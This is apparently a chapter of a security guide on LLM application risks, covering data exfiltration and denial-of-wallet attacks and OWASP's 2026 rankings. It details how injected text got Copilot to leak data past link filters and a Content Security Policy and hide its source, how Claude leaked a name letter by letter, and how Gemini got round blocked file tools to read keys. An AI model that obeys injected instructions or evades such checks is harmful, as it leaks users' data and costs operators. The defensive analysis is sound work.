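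The text arrived by ordinary email from a sender with no access to the company. Microsoft ran a classifier to catch injected instructions, so the researchers wrote the email as if its requests were for the human recipient and never mentioned an assistant. To answer an employee's question, Copilot searches for related passages, and a short email would match only a few questions. The researchers therefore sent a long one with many sections, each repeating the same instructions under a heading on a common office topic such as onboarding or leave. When an employee asked about one of those topics, Copilot retrieved the email into its context window along with the genuine documents.

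Ravia calls the attack "zero-click" because the victim didn't have to open the email or follow a link. But the victim did have to ask Copilot about a topic close enough to one of the headings.

Once the model read the attacker's instructions, it could leak anything in its context window, including the chat history, the documents Copilot had fetched to answer the question, and preloaded details such as the names of the user and the company. The attacker could not browse the whole mailbox at will, but had instructed the model to pick the most sensitive item it could see, and so didn't need to know in advance what was there.

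Getting the data out took the most work, because Microsoft had closed the obvious routes:

1. The researchers had Copilot write a link to their own server with the secret inside the address. Copilot removed outside links from its answers, but only those in the usual Markdown notation, the simple markup that chat windows turn into formatting. A variant that puts the address on a separate line got through.
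2. They replaced the link with an image in the same notation. A browser loads images by itself, so nobody had to click.
3. The browser refused, because Copilot's page carried a Content Security Policy, a list of the domains from which the page may load things, and the researchers' server wasn't on it.
4. They searched the permitted domains for one that would pass a request on. A SharePoint service did so, but only after the victim had accepted an invitation. A Microsoft Teams service fetched any address it received, with no such step.

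So the browser requested an image from Teams, and Teams fetched the researchers' address, which contained the secret. The email also contained a request never to mention the email, supposedly for compliance reasons, so Copilot's answer did not cite it as a source.

Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025 and published the advisory on June 11. It told customers that they did not need to act and that nobody had exploited the flaw, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*. According to *EchoLeak*, a case study by Reddy and Gujral (2025) based on public material, Copilot now strips images and links from outside content if their addresses are written on a separate line, and Microsoft reportedly added options to restrict Copilot's use of outside messages. Stripping links from incoming email would be a weak fix by itself,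 because an email can describe a link in plain words and the model can then write it.

*Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier flaw in the same product, found in February 2024, in which a phishing email got Copilot to search the inbox and hide the results in a link as invisible characters. The victim had to click the link for the attack to work. Microsoft fixed the flaw that July, but EchoLeak, half a year later, required no click.

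People who agree on the facts of EchoLeak classify it differently. Microsoft filed it under CWE-74, a general category for injection, and gave it a severity of 9.3 out of 10, according to the record that GCVE republishes. The US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, as *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes. Ravia finds three OWASP categories in it and considers indirect prompt injection the best fit, but argues that even this is too broad. He proposes "LLM scope violation" for cases in which text from outside gets a model to use data from inside. He compares this to stack overflow, a kind of buffer overflow whose precise name helped engineers develop a precise defence. The proposed term is useful because a program could check whether outside text and inside data are in the same context window.

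### A name spelled out in links

A case from July 2026 shows that blocking requests that contain stolen data is not enough. Claude's chat application remembers facts about its users and has a tool for fetching web pages. Anthropic had limited the tool to addresses that the user had typed or a search had returned, to keep injected text from making the model attach a secret to an address. But the tool could also follow links on pages it had already fetched.

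Willison describes how Ayush Paul exploited this. Paul built a website that offered AI assistants a link for each letter of the alphabet, with another set of links on each following page, and presented this as a way for assistants to identify their user. Claude followed the links letter by letter, and Paul extracted a user's name, home city and employer. To make the trap harder to spot, the site showed it only to visitors that identified themselves as Claude's fetching tool.

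Paul's site had supplied every address, and the model leaked information only through its choice of which ones to visit. Each choice among 26 links reveals about 4.7 bits (log₂ 26) to the server, enough to identify one letter, so an eight-letter name takes eight requests. Any list of permitted addresses can leak data this way if an attacker can see which one the agent chose. Anthropic said it had already found the problem itself, paid Paul no bounty, and stopped the tool from following links in the pages it fetches.

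### Defences and what each one stops

The simplest defence is to scan text for secrets and remove them, both before the model reads it and before anything leaves. Incoming text needs scanning because people paste configuration files and logs into a chat without noticing the passwords in them, as the Isle of Man centre points out. Scanning outgoing text works well for data with a recognisable form, such as a card number or an access key, but badly for a delivery address, which is correct in one customer's chat and a leak in another's. An attacker can also evade the scanner by asking the model to encode the data first. A scanner would have found nothing in Paul's attack either, because no single request contained more than a letter. Instructing the model to withhold certain kinds of data is weaker still, because injected text can override the instruction, as OWASP's *LLM02:2025 Sensitive Information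 Disclosure* acknowledges.

Keeping credentials out of the context window is far more reliable. The program that runs a tool can add the password after the model has produced the call, so the model never reads it and cannot repeat it. But the credential must also be out of reach of every tool the agent has. In November 2025 the company PromptArmor showed an attack on Antigravity, Google's programming environment, in which injected instructions told the Gemini model to collect cloud keys from a protected file. The file-reading tools blocked access, so the model printed the file with a terminal command. Willison advises giving such agents only test accounts with strict spending limits. Hiding a credential does not prevent confused deputy attacks, because an injected agent can still use a login it cannot see.

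Permission-aware retrieval returns only what the current user may read. The program should narrow the index to the user's own documents before searching, because if it searches the whole index and filters afterwards, the counts, scores and timings still leak. At the shop, this would keep the wholesale contract out of every other customer's search.

Checking the user's permissions would not have stopped EchoLeak, because the victim was entitled to read both the internal documents and the hostile email. Stopping it takes a rule based on where content comes from, such as answering from internal sources by default and including outside email only when the user asks for it. Reddy and Gujral write that EchoLeak "fails by design" under such a rule, yet their own matrix of defences lists the rule as failing against the automatic leak. Their text is more convincing than the matrix, which is theoretical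 because they ran no experiments. If the model never reads the email, it can't follow the instructions in it. The drawback is that an employee who wants to compare a supplier's offer with an internal budget needs both sources at once, and the rule gives no protection then.

Willison considers the ability to send data out the easiest of the three capabilities to remove without making an agent much less useful. Amazon closed a leak in its assistant Q for Business by no longer displaying links. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, which reached ChatGPT users in June 2026, limits the network requests that could carry data to an attacker. OpenAI acknowledges that injected text can still reach the model and distort its answers. Dane Stuckey, the company's security chief, recommends the mode only for people at elevated risk, because it removes some functionality.

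Lists of permitted destinations are the usual method, and attackers keep finding a permitted destination that serves them:

- Salesforce's agent could load images from a domain that the company had let expire. Researchers at Noma Security registered it and received the data, as Willison recounted in September 2025.
- Claude Cowork, Anthropic's assistant for office tasks, could contact Anthropic's own servers. In January 2026 PromptArmor supplied its own account key in the injected text, and the agent uploaded the user's files to PromptArmor's account.
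- Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could email the user's own inbox without approval. A post from May 2026 describes how such a message could contain an outside image, and opening it could send the attacker download links for the user's files.

A destination is therefore safe only if no outsider can read what arrives there and the destination won't pass requests on. The Copilot Cowork case applies to the shop, which planned to let its agent write only to the customer on the order. That rule stops a copy from going to a stranger, but the shop should also send those emails as plain text so that the customer's mail program doesn't load an attacker's image.

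Browser rules don't block requests that start outside the browser. In the ShadowLeak attack of 2025, a hidden instruction in an email made ChatGPT's Deep Research, which was connected to the user's Gmail, visit a web address containing data from the inbox. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, the request left from the provider's side, so neither the user's browser nor the employer's monitoring software would necessarily have detected it. An agent's operator therefore has to restrict and log the agent's own connections as well as the page that displays the answers. The shop needs the narrow tracking tool described earlier and a chat window that shows only the shop's own pictures.

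### Should hidden context count as secret?

OWASP advises developers to work "under the assumption that hidden context is discoverable" (2026 list, quoted by Invicti). This is a sound rule for passwords, because nobody can guarantee that a model won't repeat its instructions, and moving a password out of them and into the program takes almost no work.

The advice is harder to follow for rules that work only while customers don't know them. Suppose the shop tells its agent to treat an account as suspicious after a third refund in a year. A customer who extracts this rule will stop at two refunds. The shop can move the count into code and give the model only the result, leaving no threshold to extract. But if the agent has to judge from a customer's wording whether a complaint sounds invented, the criteria must be in the model's context, and the shop should expect some customers to learn them.

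Leaked text also helps an attacker even when it contains no secret. In one of SecureFlag's scenarios, the attacker learns only the tools' names and parameters and uses them to aim the next injection. The attack on TicketOracle's hardened prompt likewise relied on knowing that the prompt contained a list of permitted addresses. Secrecy can therefore slow an attacker, so SecureFlag recommends that developers keep tool descriptions short, limit the rate of requests and log extraction attempts. These measures are consistent with OWASP's advice, provided that the application would still be safe if they all failed.

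Anything in the context window may reach the person chatting, so the program should put nothing there that this person isn't allowed to see. The advice shouldn't be read as excluding a logged-in customer's own order record, which the agent needs. She can extract her own address and the shop's delivery policy, but she gains nothing by it. The rule does not protect her from a hostile courier page that tries to get her address for somebody else, so the shop still has to control where the agent can send it.

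## Denial of service and runaway cost

An attacker who can't misuse an agent's tools or get data out of it can still make it useless or expensive to run. In a denial of service attack, legitimate users lose access to a service, for example because a flood of requests overloads it. In a denial of wallet attack, the service may keep running while its operator pays for computation that the attacker triggers. *Persistent Billable State* (Zhang, Xia et al., 2026) traces the term "denial of wallet" to work on serverless computing, where a cloud provider's customers pay for what their programs use. The term also suits agents, because an operator who rents a model pays for every token the model reads or writes.

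Unbounded Consumption (LLM06:2026) covers both attacks, as well as copying a model by sending it many questions. An attacker can train another model on the answers, which OWASP calls functional model replication, or try to reconstruct part of the original model from its output. OWASP advises providers not to return detailed probabilities, the scores a model gives to the tokens it might have written, because they reveal more than the text does. Each question may look harmless, so the operator may notice only the volume. The kitchen shop has little to lose from having the model copied if it rents a general one, but a stranger could still collect training data through the shop's chat window, and the shop would pay for the usage.

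### How the cost of a run grows

OWASP's 2026 entry, as quoted by Invicti, emphasises that attackers "can trigger disproportionately expensive computation at negligible cost to themselves". Opening an ordinary web page makes the server do a small amount of work, whereas typing one sentence into an agent's chat window may set off pages of reasoning and a chain of tool calls, with another call to the model after each.

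In a long run, most of the input cost comes from rereading, since each call includes all the text of the one before. If the context window holds c tokens at the first call and grows by d tokens per step, the first call reads c tokens, the second c + d, and the nth c + (n − 1)d. The whole run of n steps therefore reads

nc + dn(n − 1)/2

tokens. Suppose the shop's instructions, tool descriptions, delivery policy and the customer's message take up 5,000 tokens, and each step adds 2,000. The question about the kettle took four calls, which read 32,000 tokens. Ten calls read 140,000 tokens and a hundred read 10.4 million. Ten times as many steps cost about 74 times as much, because the second term grows with the square of n.

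*Clawdrain* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses July 2026 list rates that work out at $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens for Claude Sonnet 4.6. At the input rate, the kettle question costs the shop about 10 cents, ten steps cost 42 cents, and a hundred steps cost $31.

The formula holds until the context window is full. *Your Token Is Gone* (2026) reports an experiment in which a single agent reworked and criticised its own output for 50 rounds. It had used 6,976 tokens in total after five rounds and 1.33 million after fifty. From round 15 onward, every call reached the model's limit of 32,768 tokens, so each further round used the same number of tokens. A larger window raises that limit and so makes a loop more expensive. The number of calls alone is a poor guide to cost. In the same experiment, a group of agents with equal roles made 150 calls over 50 rounds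 but used only 304,447 tokens, because no round took more than about 7,000.

### What caching changes

Many providers charge less for input they have already processed. Between two calls in a run, the context window usually changes only at the end, so the provider can store its work on the earlier part and reuse it. The operator then pays full price only for new text, which totals c + d(n − 1) tokens over the run.

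If stored tokens cost a tenth of the normal price, the hundred-step run's 203,000 new tokens and about 10.2 million stored ones cost as much as 1.22 million tokens at full price. Its input cost falls from $31 to $3.67, and the ten-step run's falls from 42 cents to 10. The discount is larger for longer runs, but the hundred-step run still costs 35 times as much as the ten-step one.

The discount ends when the stored work expires, so an attacker who waits long enough between messages can make the shop pay full price for the whole history again. It also applies only to text that is identical from the beginning, so a program that rewrites earlier messages loses it.

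Dong and colleagues found that about 95% of the attack's input came from a cache in their most expensive run on Claude Sonnet 4.6. With a 90% discount on cached input, the attack would raise the input bill to about 3.1 times the normal amount instead of 5.1 times. The discount would not change the ratio on Gemini 2.5 Pro, because new and cached input both grew about sixteenfold.

### Ways to exhaust an agent

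The simplest method is oversized input. If a customer pastes 100,000 tokens of text into the shop's chat and the agent takes ten steps, the model reads 1.14 million tokens, about eight times as many as without the paste. The shop can limit message length, but the fetch tool needs a limit too, or the attacker can put the same text on a web page.

Many models write intermediate reasoning before they answer, and providers charge for this text even when users never see it. *OverThink* (2025) hid decoy problems in the outside data that an application gives to its model. The model worked on the decoys and still gave the expected answer, so users had little reason to suspect an attack. Reasoning tokens rose by up to 46 times on one set of questions and up to 12.7 times in coding agents. Filtering, paraphrasing and prompt-injection guardrails were largely ineffective against the attack.

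Later work has examined what makes a model reason for so long. *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems* (2026) studies robots that use a model to interpret what they see. In its July 2026 experiments, arbitrary text in the robot's view did not reliably slow it down. The strongest triggers combined a quantitative scenario with an ethical conflict, an instruction to reason and a formatting rule. Words that signal long reasoning appeared within the first 32 tokens of output, and the researchers used them to rank candidate attacks with little compute. An operator could perhaps use the same words to cut a response short. Overthinking can also happen without an attacker. *Inducing Overthink* (2026) cites research in which reasoning models repeated themselves in loops when a question lacked a necessary premise. A customer could cause this by forgetting to say which parcel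 she means.

Operators who host their own model risk an outage as well as a large bill, because long answers occupy hardware that other users need. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ThinkTrap*, searched for short prompts that produce extremely long output, using only the length of the answers as feedback. They then sent these prompts to their own service, which ran on 16 accelerator chips. Five requests a minute, half the rate that commercial services often allow, made responses up to 100 times slower and cut throughput to as little as 1% of normal.

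A hostile tool can keep an agent in a loop by returning results that prompt it to call the tool again. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, a search tool reports 200 partial matches and suggests the next page. In *Beyond Max Tokens*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) built tool servers that withheld the real result until the agent completed a "calibration", which required calling the tool several times and writing out a long list of numbers each time. The agent usually still completed the user's task, so a check of the final answer would have found nothing wrong.

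Agents can also use up tokens by replying to each other. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes a case in which an outsider set two deployed agents replying to each other, and the exchange lasted at least nine days. It used only about 60,000 tokens, and a user kept prompting the agents every few messages, so it is weak evidence of runaway cost. The agents also tended to start background processes with no end condition in response to harmless requests, which seems a more serious problem for an operator.

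Agents can overrun their budgets without an attacker. Khan (2026), in *Token Budgets*, collected 63 confirmed cases from 2023 to 2026, mostly from public reports on GitHub. A retry loop that costs a few cents per attempt can add up to thousands of dollars before anyone notices. Khan looked only for overruns, so the collection shows that they recur across many projects but not how common they are.

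OWASP's 2026 entry also mentions stolen credentials. Someone who obtains the shop's key for the model provider can send requests directly to the provider for any purpose. These requests bypass the shop's own program, so its limits have no effect. Only a limit that the provider attaches to the key can stop the spending.

**Induced refusals.** An attacker can also deny service by getting the agent to refuse requests, which takes little computation. A gift-giver might write in a delivery note that the order is under investigation and that the agent must not discuss it, so the agent declines to help when the recipient asks about her parcel. If the agent saves the claim in its memory, later customers may get the same refusal. The chatbot that reported no job openings failed in a similar way, because an attacker had stored a record imitating its own answer.

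Spending limits won't detect such an attack, since a refusal costs less than an answer. OWASP's 2025 text on Unbounded Consumption does not cover this case, and Prompt Injection (LLM01:2026) fits the cause better. The shop could track the share of chats that end in a refusal and investigate when it rises, or regularly test the agent with an order whose correct answer it knows.

### What the amplification factors measure

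Researchers usually report an amplification factor, which is resource use under attack divided by some baseline. The baselines differ too much for the factors below to be ranked against each other.

| Source | Model | What it counts | Largest increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, September 2026 | Six model families, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B | All input in a session, divided by the input of the first call | 14,293 times |
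| Zhou and colleagues, January 2026 | Mistral Large | Output tokens per query, from 87 to 57,255 | 658 times |
| Zhou and colleagues, January 2026 | Llama 3.3 70B | Output tokens per query, from 260 to 81,830 | 315 times |
| Dong and colleagues, 2026 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Input tokens per request, from 13,337 to 218,697 | 16.4 times |
| Dong and colleagues, 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Input tokens per request, from 60,593 to 310,394 | 5.1 times |
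| Dong and colleagues, 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Flash | Input tokens per request, from 54,011 to 154,844 | 2.9 times |

The largest factor is the least informative about cost, because Zhang and colleagues started each session with a message of 2 to 10 tokens and so divided by a small number. By the same measure, the shop's hundred-step run has a factor of 2,080. If its first call held only 50 tokens, the factor would be nearly 200,000, although the run would cost slightly less. The prices Zhang and colleagues report are more useful. The most expensive attack session cost 3.40 dollars, compared with 2.5 cents for the most expensive harmless one, and 51 of the 69 attack sessions with known prices cost more than 10 cents. However, they had prices for only nine harmless sessions, and several of the models date from 2024.

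The difference between 658 and 16 has two likely causes. First, the baselines differed. Zhou and colleagues ran a simulated agent on simple tasks that normally needed very little output. Dong and colleagues put a similar "calibration" into a skill, an add-on containing instructions, for the personal agent OpenClaw. A normal request there had a much larger baseline because it already carried a long system prompt and the descriptions of every installed skill. Second, Dong and colleagues' agents could run code, and Gemini and DeepSeek wrote short scripts to produce the lists of numbers. Gemini's output never exceeded 1,273 tokens, but rereading the context still drove up the cost.

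The worst attack raised the price of a request from 2 cents to 29 cents on Gemini and from 19 cents to $1.01 on Claude. These are upper bounds, because Dong and colleagues applied no cache discount. The $1.01 Claude run also failed to return the correct result.

An attack can do more damage if it starts small. When Zhang and colleagues' tool returned bulky results from the start on Llama 3.3 70B, all nine sessions ended within two turns, with an average factor of 22.6. When the tool began with small results and enlarged them later, the average factor was 385.7.

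### What each limit stops

| Control | What it limits | What it stops | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request limit | Messages per user per minute | Floods of messages | One message that starts a long run |
| Size limit | Tokens in a message or tool result | Oversized input | Many results of normal size |
| Step limit | Model or tool calls per run | Loops | Long reasoning in one step; many short runs |
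| Token budget | Tokens read and written per run | Loops and long output | Many runs, each within budget |
| Spending cap | Money per user, key or day | Any loss beyond the cap | Nothing, but users may lose the service |
| Circuit breaker | Abnormal growth, speed or spending | Sudden attacks, often early | Attacks that stay below its threshold |

A circuit breaker is a program that halts a run or a whole service when some measure crosses a threshold. Controls that count tokens, steps or money have an advantage over filters, because an attacker gains nothing by rewording the text. Zhou and colleagues found that monitoring models flagged their attack in fewer than 3% of cases. Token caps and limits on tool calls bounded the cost, but the attack mostly adjusted by using up whatever they allowed.

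An application has to enforce its budget before each call. Khan points out that most alerts and software breakers detect an overrun only after the operator has incurred the cost of the call that caused it. The application can instead estimate a call's maximum cost beforehand, reserve that amount, and refuse the call if the budget can't cover it. The default estimator in Khan's system reserved four to six times the actual cost, so the system could refuse calls that the budget would have covered.

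Parallel agents can also overspend a shared budget. If three agents each check a budget of one dollar before any of them has recorded its spending, each may conclude that it can spend 60 cents. In Khan's tests, parallel agents overspent in all 30 runs with an unprotected counter, and in none of 30 runs with a counter that only one agent could update at a time. Reasoning models need separate settings, because some providers charge for hidden reasoning that a limit on output length does not bound. Microsoft notes that in one popular gateway, a program that sits between applications and model providers, team budgets can cap a whole loop only if all its calls use the same team key.

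Zhang and colleagues combined limits on context size, context growth, repeated tool use and spending. They replayed 41 recorded attacks at three levels of strictness, and the combination stopped every one. The check on context growth made most of the early detections. Without it, the attacks it normally caught first ran for two to four more turns and cost 4 to 15 times as much. It raised two false alarms in 1,050 harmless runs.

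Recorded attacks cannot adapt to a defence, so Zhang and colleagues also constructed seven sequences using knowledge of the thresholds. Most were built to stay below the growth check, but the other limits caught them. The highest cost before a stop was 10.5 cents. This is encouraging, but the test does not cover an attacker who spreads the cost over many sessions.

Strict limits also interrupt legitimate work. A limit of five consecutive tool steps cut off all 60 harmless tasks that needed 8 to 12 steps. When the program applied the limit only if the context was also growing suspiciously, it interrupted none of these tasks and still stopped the recorded attacks. With a fixed cap of 10 cents, agents running on Mistral Small 4 completed 13 of 24 tasks. They completed 22 when the program could raise the cap to 13 and then 16 cents after confirming that the agent had reached a milestone, ignoring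 claims of progress from the model or its tools. An adjustable budget works well where code can recognise progress. The shop's program can check that the agent has found the order and read the parcel's status, but an open-ended research task may have no such milestones.

Shortening an agent's history lowers the cost of each step but doesn't limit the number of steps. Zhang and colleagues used ordinary code to replace old tool results with short summaries of the facts. On 12 tasks that needed earlier results, agents completed 10 or 11 with the summaries, depending on the provider, but only 2 when the code deleted the old results. On another set of tasks, keeping the full results cost 21% to 36% more than deleting or summarising them, even after cache discounts.

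### How a cap becomes an outage

An attacker can ask the shop's agent to read a page on the attacker's own website. Each page adds about 2,000 tokens and ends with a request to read the next. With no limits, one message that leads to a hundred steps costs the shop 31 dollars before any cache discount. A limit of ten messages a minute doesn't help much, because the attacker can start ten such runs every minute.

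A step limit of ten reduces the cost of each run to 42 cents. But an attacker who opens a new chat for each message and stays within both limits can still cost the shop about 6,000 dollars a day. If stored tokens cost a tenth of the normal price, the daily cost is about 1,500 dollars.

The shop therefore sets a spending cap of 200 dollars a day for the whole agent. This limits its loss, but without the cache discount the attacker reaches the cap in 48 minutes, and no customer can use the agent until the next day, so the denial of wallet has become a denial of service. Zhang and colleagues describe the same trade-off in a single session, where a budget may run out before the agent finishes the user's task, but without one the cost can keep growing.

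Smaller allowances make the outage harder to cause. The shop could require a login and allow each customer 2 dollars a day, so an attacker would need a hundred accounts to use up the shop's cap. Visitors who haven't logged in could share a small separate allowance, so that exhausting it wouldn't affect logged-in customers. The narrow tracking tool described earlier would prevent this particular attack.

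An attacker can also use up a customer's allowance. If hostile text on the courier's page sends the agent into a loop while it serves the customer with the missing kettle, the loop spends her 2 dollars, and she can't ask another question that day. The program should give each run a budget of, say, 20 cents and stop the run when it reaches that limit. This would cover the 10 cents her question normally costs and keep most of her allowance. A thief with the shop's provider key can cause a wider outage by spending up to the key's cap, so the shop needs an alert well before the cap and a quick way to replace the key.

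OWASP recommends that a system under heavy load keep working in part instead of failing completely. When the agent reaches its cap, the shop's website can show an order status page, which needs no model, and a form for contacting staff. Customers would lose the chat but could still track their parcels.

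## Which categories are most exposed according to votes and records

The kitchen shop cannot make every repair at once, so it must choose whether to start with the database account, the fetch tool, the chat window or the spending limits. A ranked list of risks is less help than it seems, because "most exposed" has several meanings, and a category can rank first in one sense and near the bottom in another.

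### Five meanings of exposure

Exposure most simply means prevalence, the share of applications with the flaw, which OWASP measures only for its web list. It can also mean the number of incidents in public records, or the importance practitioners give a risk when they vote. Severity is the harm that one successful attack does, and the attack success rate is how often an attack works when a tester tries it on a particular system.

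Rankings based on votes and on incident records often differ. Prompt Injection (LLM01:2026) came first in the vote for the LLM list, but it would not have made the top ten if OWASP had ranked categories by incidents alone. It also has no single attack success rate, because models differ so much in how well they resist it.

Incident counts are the hardest to interpret, because each one is the product of several quantities:

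recorded incidents = applications with the flaw × attacks on each × share that succeed × share that reach a public database × share filed under this category

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10,000 applications are open to prompt injection and attackers try each one 100 times a year. If one attempt in 1,000 succeeds, there are 1,000 successful attacks. If one in 20 of these reaches a database, and four out of five of those are filed under another category, 10 remain under Prompt Injection. If instead one attempt in 100 succeeds but only one success in 200 reaches the database, the count is still 10, although there were 10,000 successful attacks rather than 1,000.

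### How OWASP combined votes with incidents

Every earlier edition of the LLM Top 10 relied only on practitioners' votes. For the 2026 edition, OWASP compared the vote with 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms involving AI. The project built classifiers, programs that sort records into categories, and used them to sort 6,639 of the incidents. It excluded the other 1,075 (14%) because they lacked enough detail. Steve Wilson, who founded the project, told ReversingLabs that this was the first time in three years that it had enough data to influence the decision.

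The vote carried 75% of the weight and the incidents 25%. The project leads, quoted by Help Net Security, call the list a "consensus product" that one noisy year of data should not overturn. They intended the 25% weight to be enough to move an entry by a tier when votes and incidents differ sharply. Neither votes nor incidents measure severity directly.

According to Invicti, the vote and the incident records ranked two categories very differently. Prompt Injection was first in the vote but outside the top ten in the incidents. Misinformation (LLM07:2026) was near the bottom of the vote and near the top of the incidents, the widest gap on the list. It ended up seventh, two places higher than in 2025.

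A weighted average of ranks would not have produced this list. Prompt Injection ranked 1 in the vote and no higher than 11 in incidents, so it would score at least 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5. Sensitive Information Disclosure (LLM02:2026), which ranked about the same in both, would score about 2 and come first. OWASP must therefore have combined something other than ranks, or made a final adjustment by judgement. It could have used scores from 0 to 1. Prompt Injection would then get 0.75 if it scored 1 in the vote and 0 in incidents, and a category that scored 0.8 in incidents would need about 0.73 in the vote to overtake it. Either way, Prompt Injection's first place comes almost entirely from the vote.

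Accounts of the list differ on which category has the closest agreement between votes and incidents. Respan reports that it is Sensitive Information Disclosure, and that OWASP therefore has the most confidence in that category. Michael Bargury of Zenity, quoted in OWASP's announcement (2026), names Excessive Agency (LLM03:2026). Invicti makes both claims in different parts of its article. The claims are compatible if disclosure ranks the same in the votes and the incident records, while both support Excessive Agency's rise from sixth place to third. Bargury's company sells security for agents, so it has an interest in that rise, but the incidents also support it.

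Advait Patel, a cloud security engineer, told ReversingLabs that votes reflect what practitioners worry about and work on, while incidents show what has caused harm. Earlier editions also influence the votes. Prompt Injection has been first on every LLM list since 2023, and people who have organised their work around that list are likely to vote for Prompt Injection again.

### The defence-effort argument

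OWASP explains the low count for Prompt Injection by the work that goes into preventing it. "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database", it writes in a passage that Infosecurity Magazine quotes. Help Net Security reports that OWASP calls this a "defense effect". The argument has five steps:

1. Teams put more effort into stopping prompt injection than into most other risks.
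2. This effort prevents many injections that would otherwise succeed.
3. Public databases mostly record attacks that succeeded, so prevented attacks leave no trace.
4. The incident count therefore understates the danger of prompt injection.
5. The vote is therefore a better guide to its rank.

The first step is plausible, since many companies sell filters and researchers publish a lot on the subject. But the main evidence for it comes from practitioners, who are also the voters.

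The evidence for the second step is mixed. Newer models resist fixed test attacks much better than older ones, so some of the effort has worked. But Wilson told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving their techniques faster than models are learning to detect them. If so, successful injections should be getting more common, and defence alone would not explain why so few are on record.

The third step is only partly true, because vulnerability databases also record flaws that nobody has exploited. EchoLeak has an entry, for example, although Microsoft said that nobody had exploited it. Effort can therefore also raise the count, since the researchers who study prompt injection most intensively publish what they find. Whether effort raises or lowers the count overall depends on how much of it goes into finding flaws and how much into blocking attacks.

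The fourth step is ambiguous, because danger can mean the harm that would occur without defences or the harm that still occurs with them. If defences keep injections rare, the low count correctly reflects the remaining harm but understates the harm that would occur if teams stopped defending. That potential harm is still a good reason to keep Prompt Injection at the top of a list that tells teams what to defend against. It is also the relevant measure for a team that has just connected its first agent and has no defences. A team that wants to know whether its filter is good enough needs a measure of the remaining harm, which the vote does not provide.

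Sensitive Information Disclosure is also hard to reconcile with the argument that a category's incident count is low because teams work hard against it. Teams work hard to prevent leaks too, yet leaks rank about the same by incidents as they do in the vote, where they came second. OWASP could reply that leaks have many causes, so blocking one leaves the others. That may well be right, but then a low count depends on how a category is defined as well as on how hard people work against it.

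Another weakness is that the argument fits any result, because OWASP could treat a high count as evidence that prompt injection is dangerous and a low count as evidence that teams are holding off a danger. To test the argument, OWASP would need information from outside the databases, such as how many attempts operators blocked, or how often injections succeed at organisations with few defences compared with those with many.

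DCOD's *OWASP Top 10 LLM 2026* (2026), a Swiss article, goes further than OWASP and attributes the near absence of injection to filters that companies have deployed on a massive scale. Invicti likewise says that low counts mean the defences are working. The incident data can't support either claim, so a low count is not evidence that an operator's filter works. Both claims also fit badly with OWASP's advice to assume that someone will eventually fool the model.

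### Other explanations for the low count

**Under-reporting.** An operator may not notice that an agent has been injected, especially if the logs do not record what the model read. Under-reporting affects every category, so it explains a low rank only if it affects Prompt Injection more than the others, which it probably does. Customers can notice a wrong answer and complain in public, but they cannot see their address being sent out in a web request. The title of Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* (2026) would be hard to reconcile with the defence effect, because it implies that many attacks succeed. Companies also have little obligation to report them. A new European reporting duty took effect on September 11, 2026, but it is aimed at something else, as Constantin (2026) points out in *The hardest AI security problems now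 live in what an agent is permitted to do*.

According to DCOD, the entry points in OWASP's diagram of the ten risks are Prompt Injection, Supply Chain, and Data and Model Poisoning, and the final impacts are leaked data, excessive consumption and misinformation. People who report an incident usually know the impact first and may never learn the cause, so databases built from their reports will contain many impacts and few entry points. This fits both of the sharp disagreements, which concern Prompt Injection, an entry point, and Misinformation, an impact.

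It also suggests that the two gaps may partly be the same gap. A job seeker misled by the injected chatbot that reported no openings would complain of false information, and a classifier that read the complaint would have good reason to file it under Misinformation. This explanation is limited, however, because Excessive Agency is an amplifier and its rank in the incidents matches its high rank in the vote, so the records must contain some information about what happened before the damage.

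A single incident can fall under several categories. If hidden text on a courier's page gets a shop's agent to email an order record to a stranger, the incident involves Prompt Injection, Excessive Agency and Sensitive Information Disclosure. A classifier that has to choose one may choose the category that matches the last step, because the incident report mostly describes that step. Human experts also had difficulty choosing one category for EchoLeak.

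**What counts as an incident.** The kinds of record a collection includes can also decide its ranking. *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents*, a public dataset separate from OWASP's ranking exercise, counts real attacks, published vulnerabilities, attacks demonstrated by researchers and findings from security tests. It also has an entry for each probe in garak, an Nvidia scanner that tries known attacks on a model, so a type of attack can appear as an incident even if nobody has used it outside a test. These entries add to the count for Prompt Injection. A wrong answer that no attack caused does not fit any of the dataset's kinds of incident, so Misinformation would rank low there. It ranked high in OWASP's collection, very probably because OWASP included a database of AI harms.

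Merging duplicate records also changes the totals. The dataset treats two records as one if they share a vulnerability number, a source number or a web address, or if they have similar titles and are dated within a year of each other. Without these rules, a famous flaw with an official record, a research article and three news stories could count five times.

These explanations could all be true, and they lower different factors in the formula for recorded incidents. The defence effect lowers the share of attacks that succeed. Under-reporting lowers the share that reach a database, while missing causes and single labels lower the share filed under Prompt Injection. OWASP could distinguish the last two explanations from the others by labelling every step in a sample of its disclosure and agency incidents. If many of them began with injected text, the records do contain prompt injection that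 was not counted in the ranking.

### One hundred advisories, labelled by hand

In *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026) searched GitHub's security advisories from January 2025 to January 2026 for terms connected with language models, such as the names of model makers and agent frameworks, and found 295 advisories. These are public notices that describe a vulnerability in a software package and which versions it affects.

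A matching word does not prove that a package involves a language model, so the researchers reviewed all 133 affected packages. They judged that 84 were built around a language model, 16 were common supporting software such as vector databases, and 33 were unrelated. The first two groups accounted for 260 advisories, from which the researchers drew a random sample of 100. Two researchers independently assigned each sampled advisory to one or more categories of the 2025 LLM Top 10, then settled their disagreements by discussion. Their agreement before the discussion was good for this kind of work, at 0.76 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, and 0.95 on Gwet's AC1, a similar measure that handles rare labels better.

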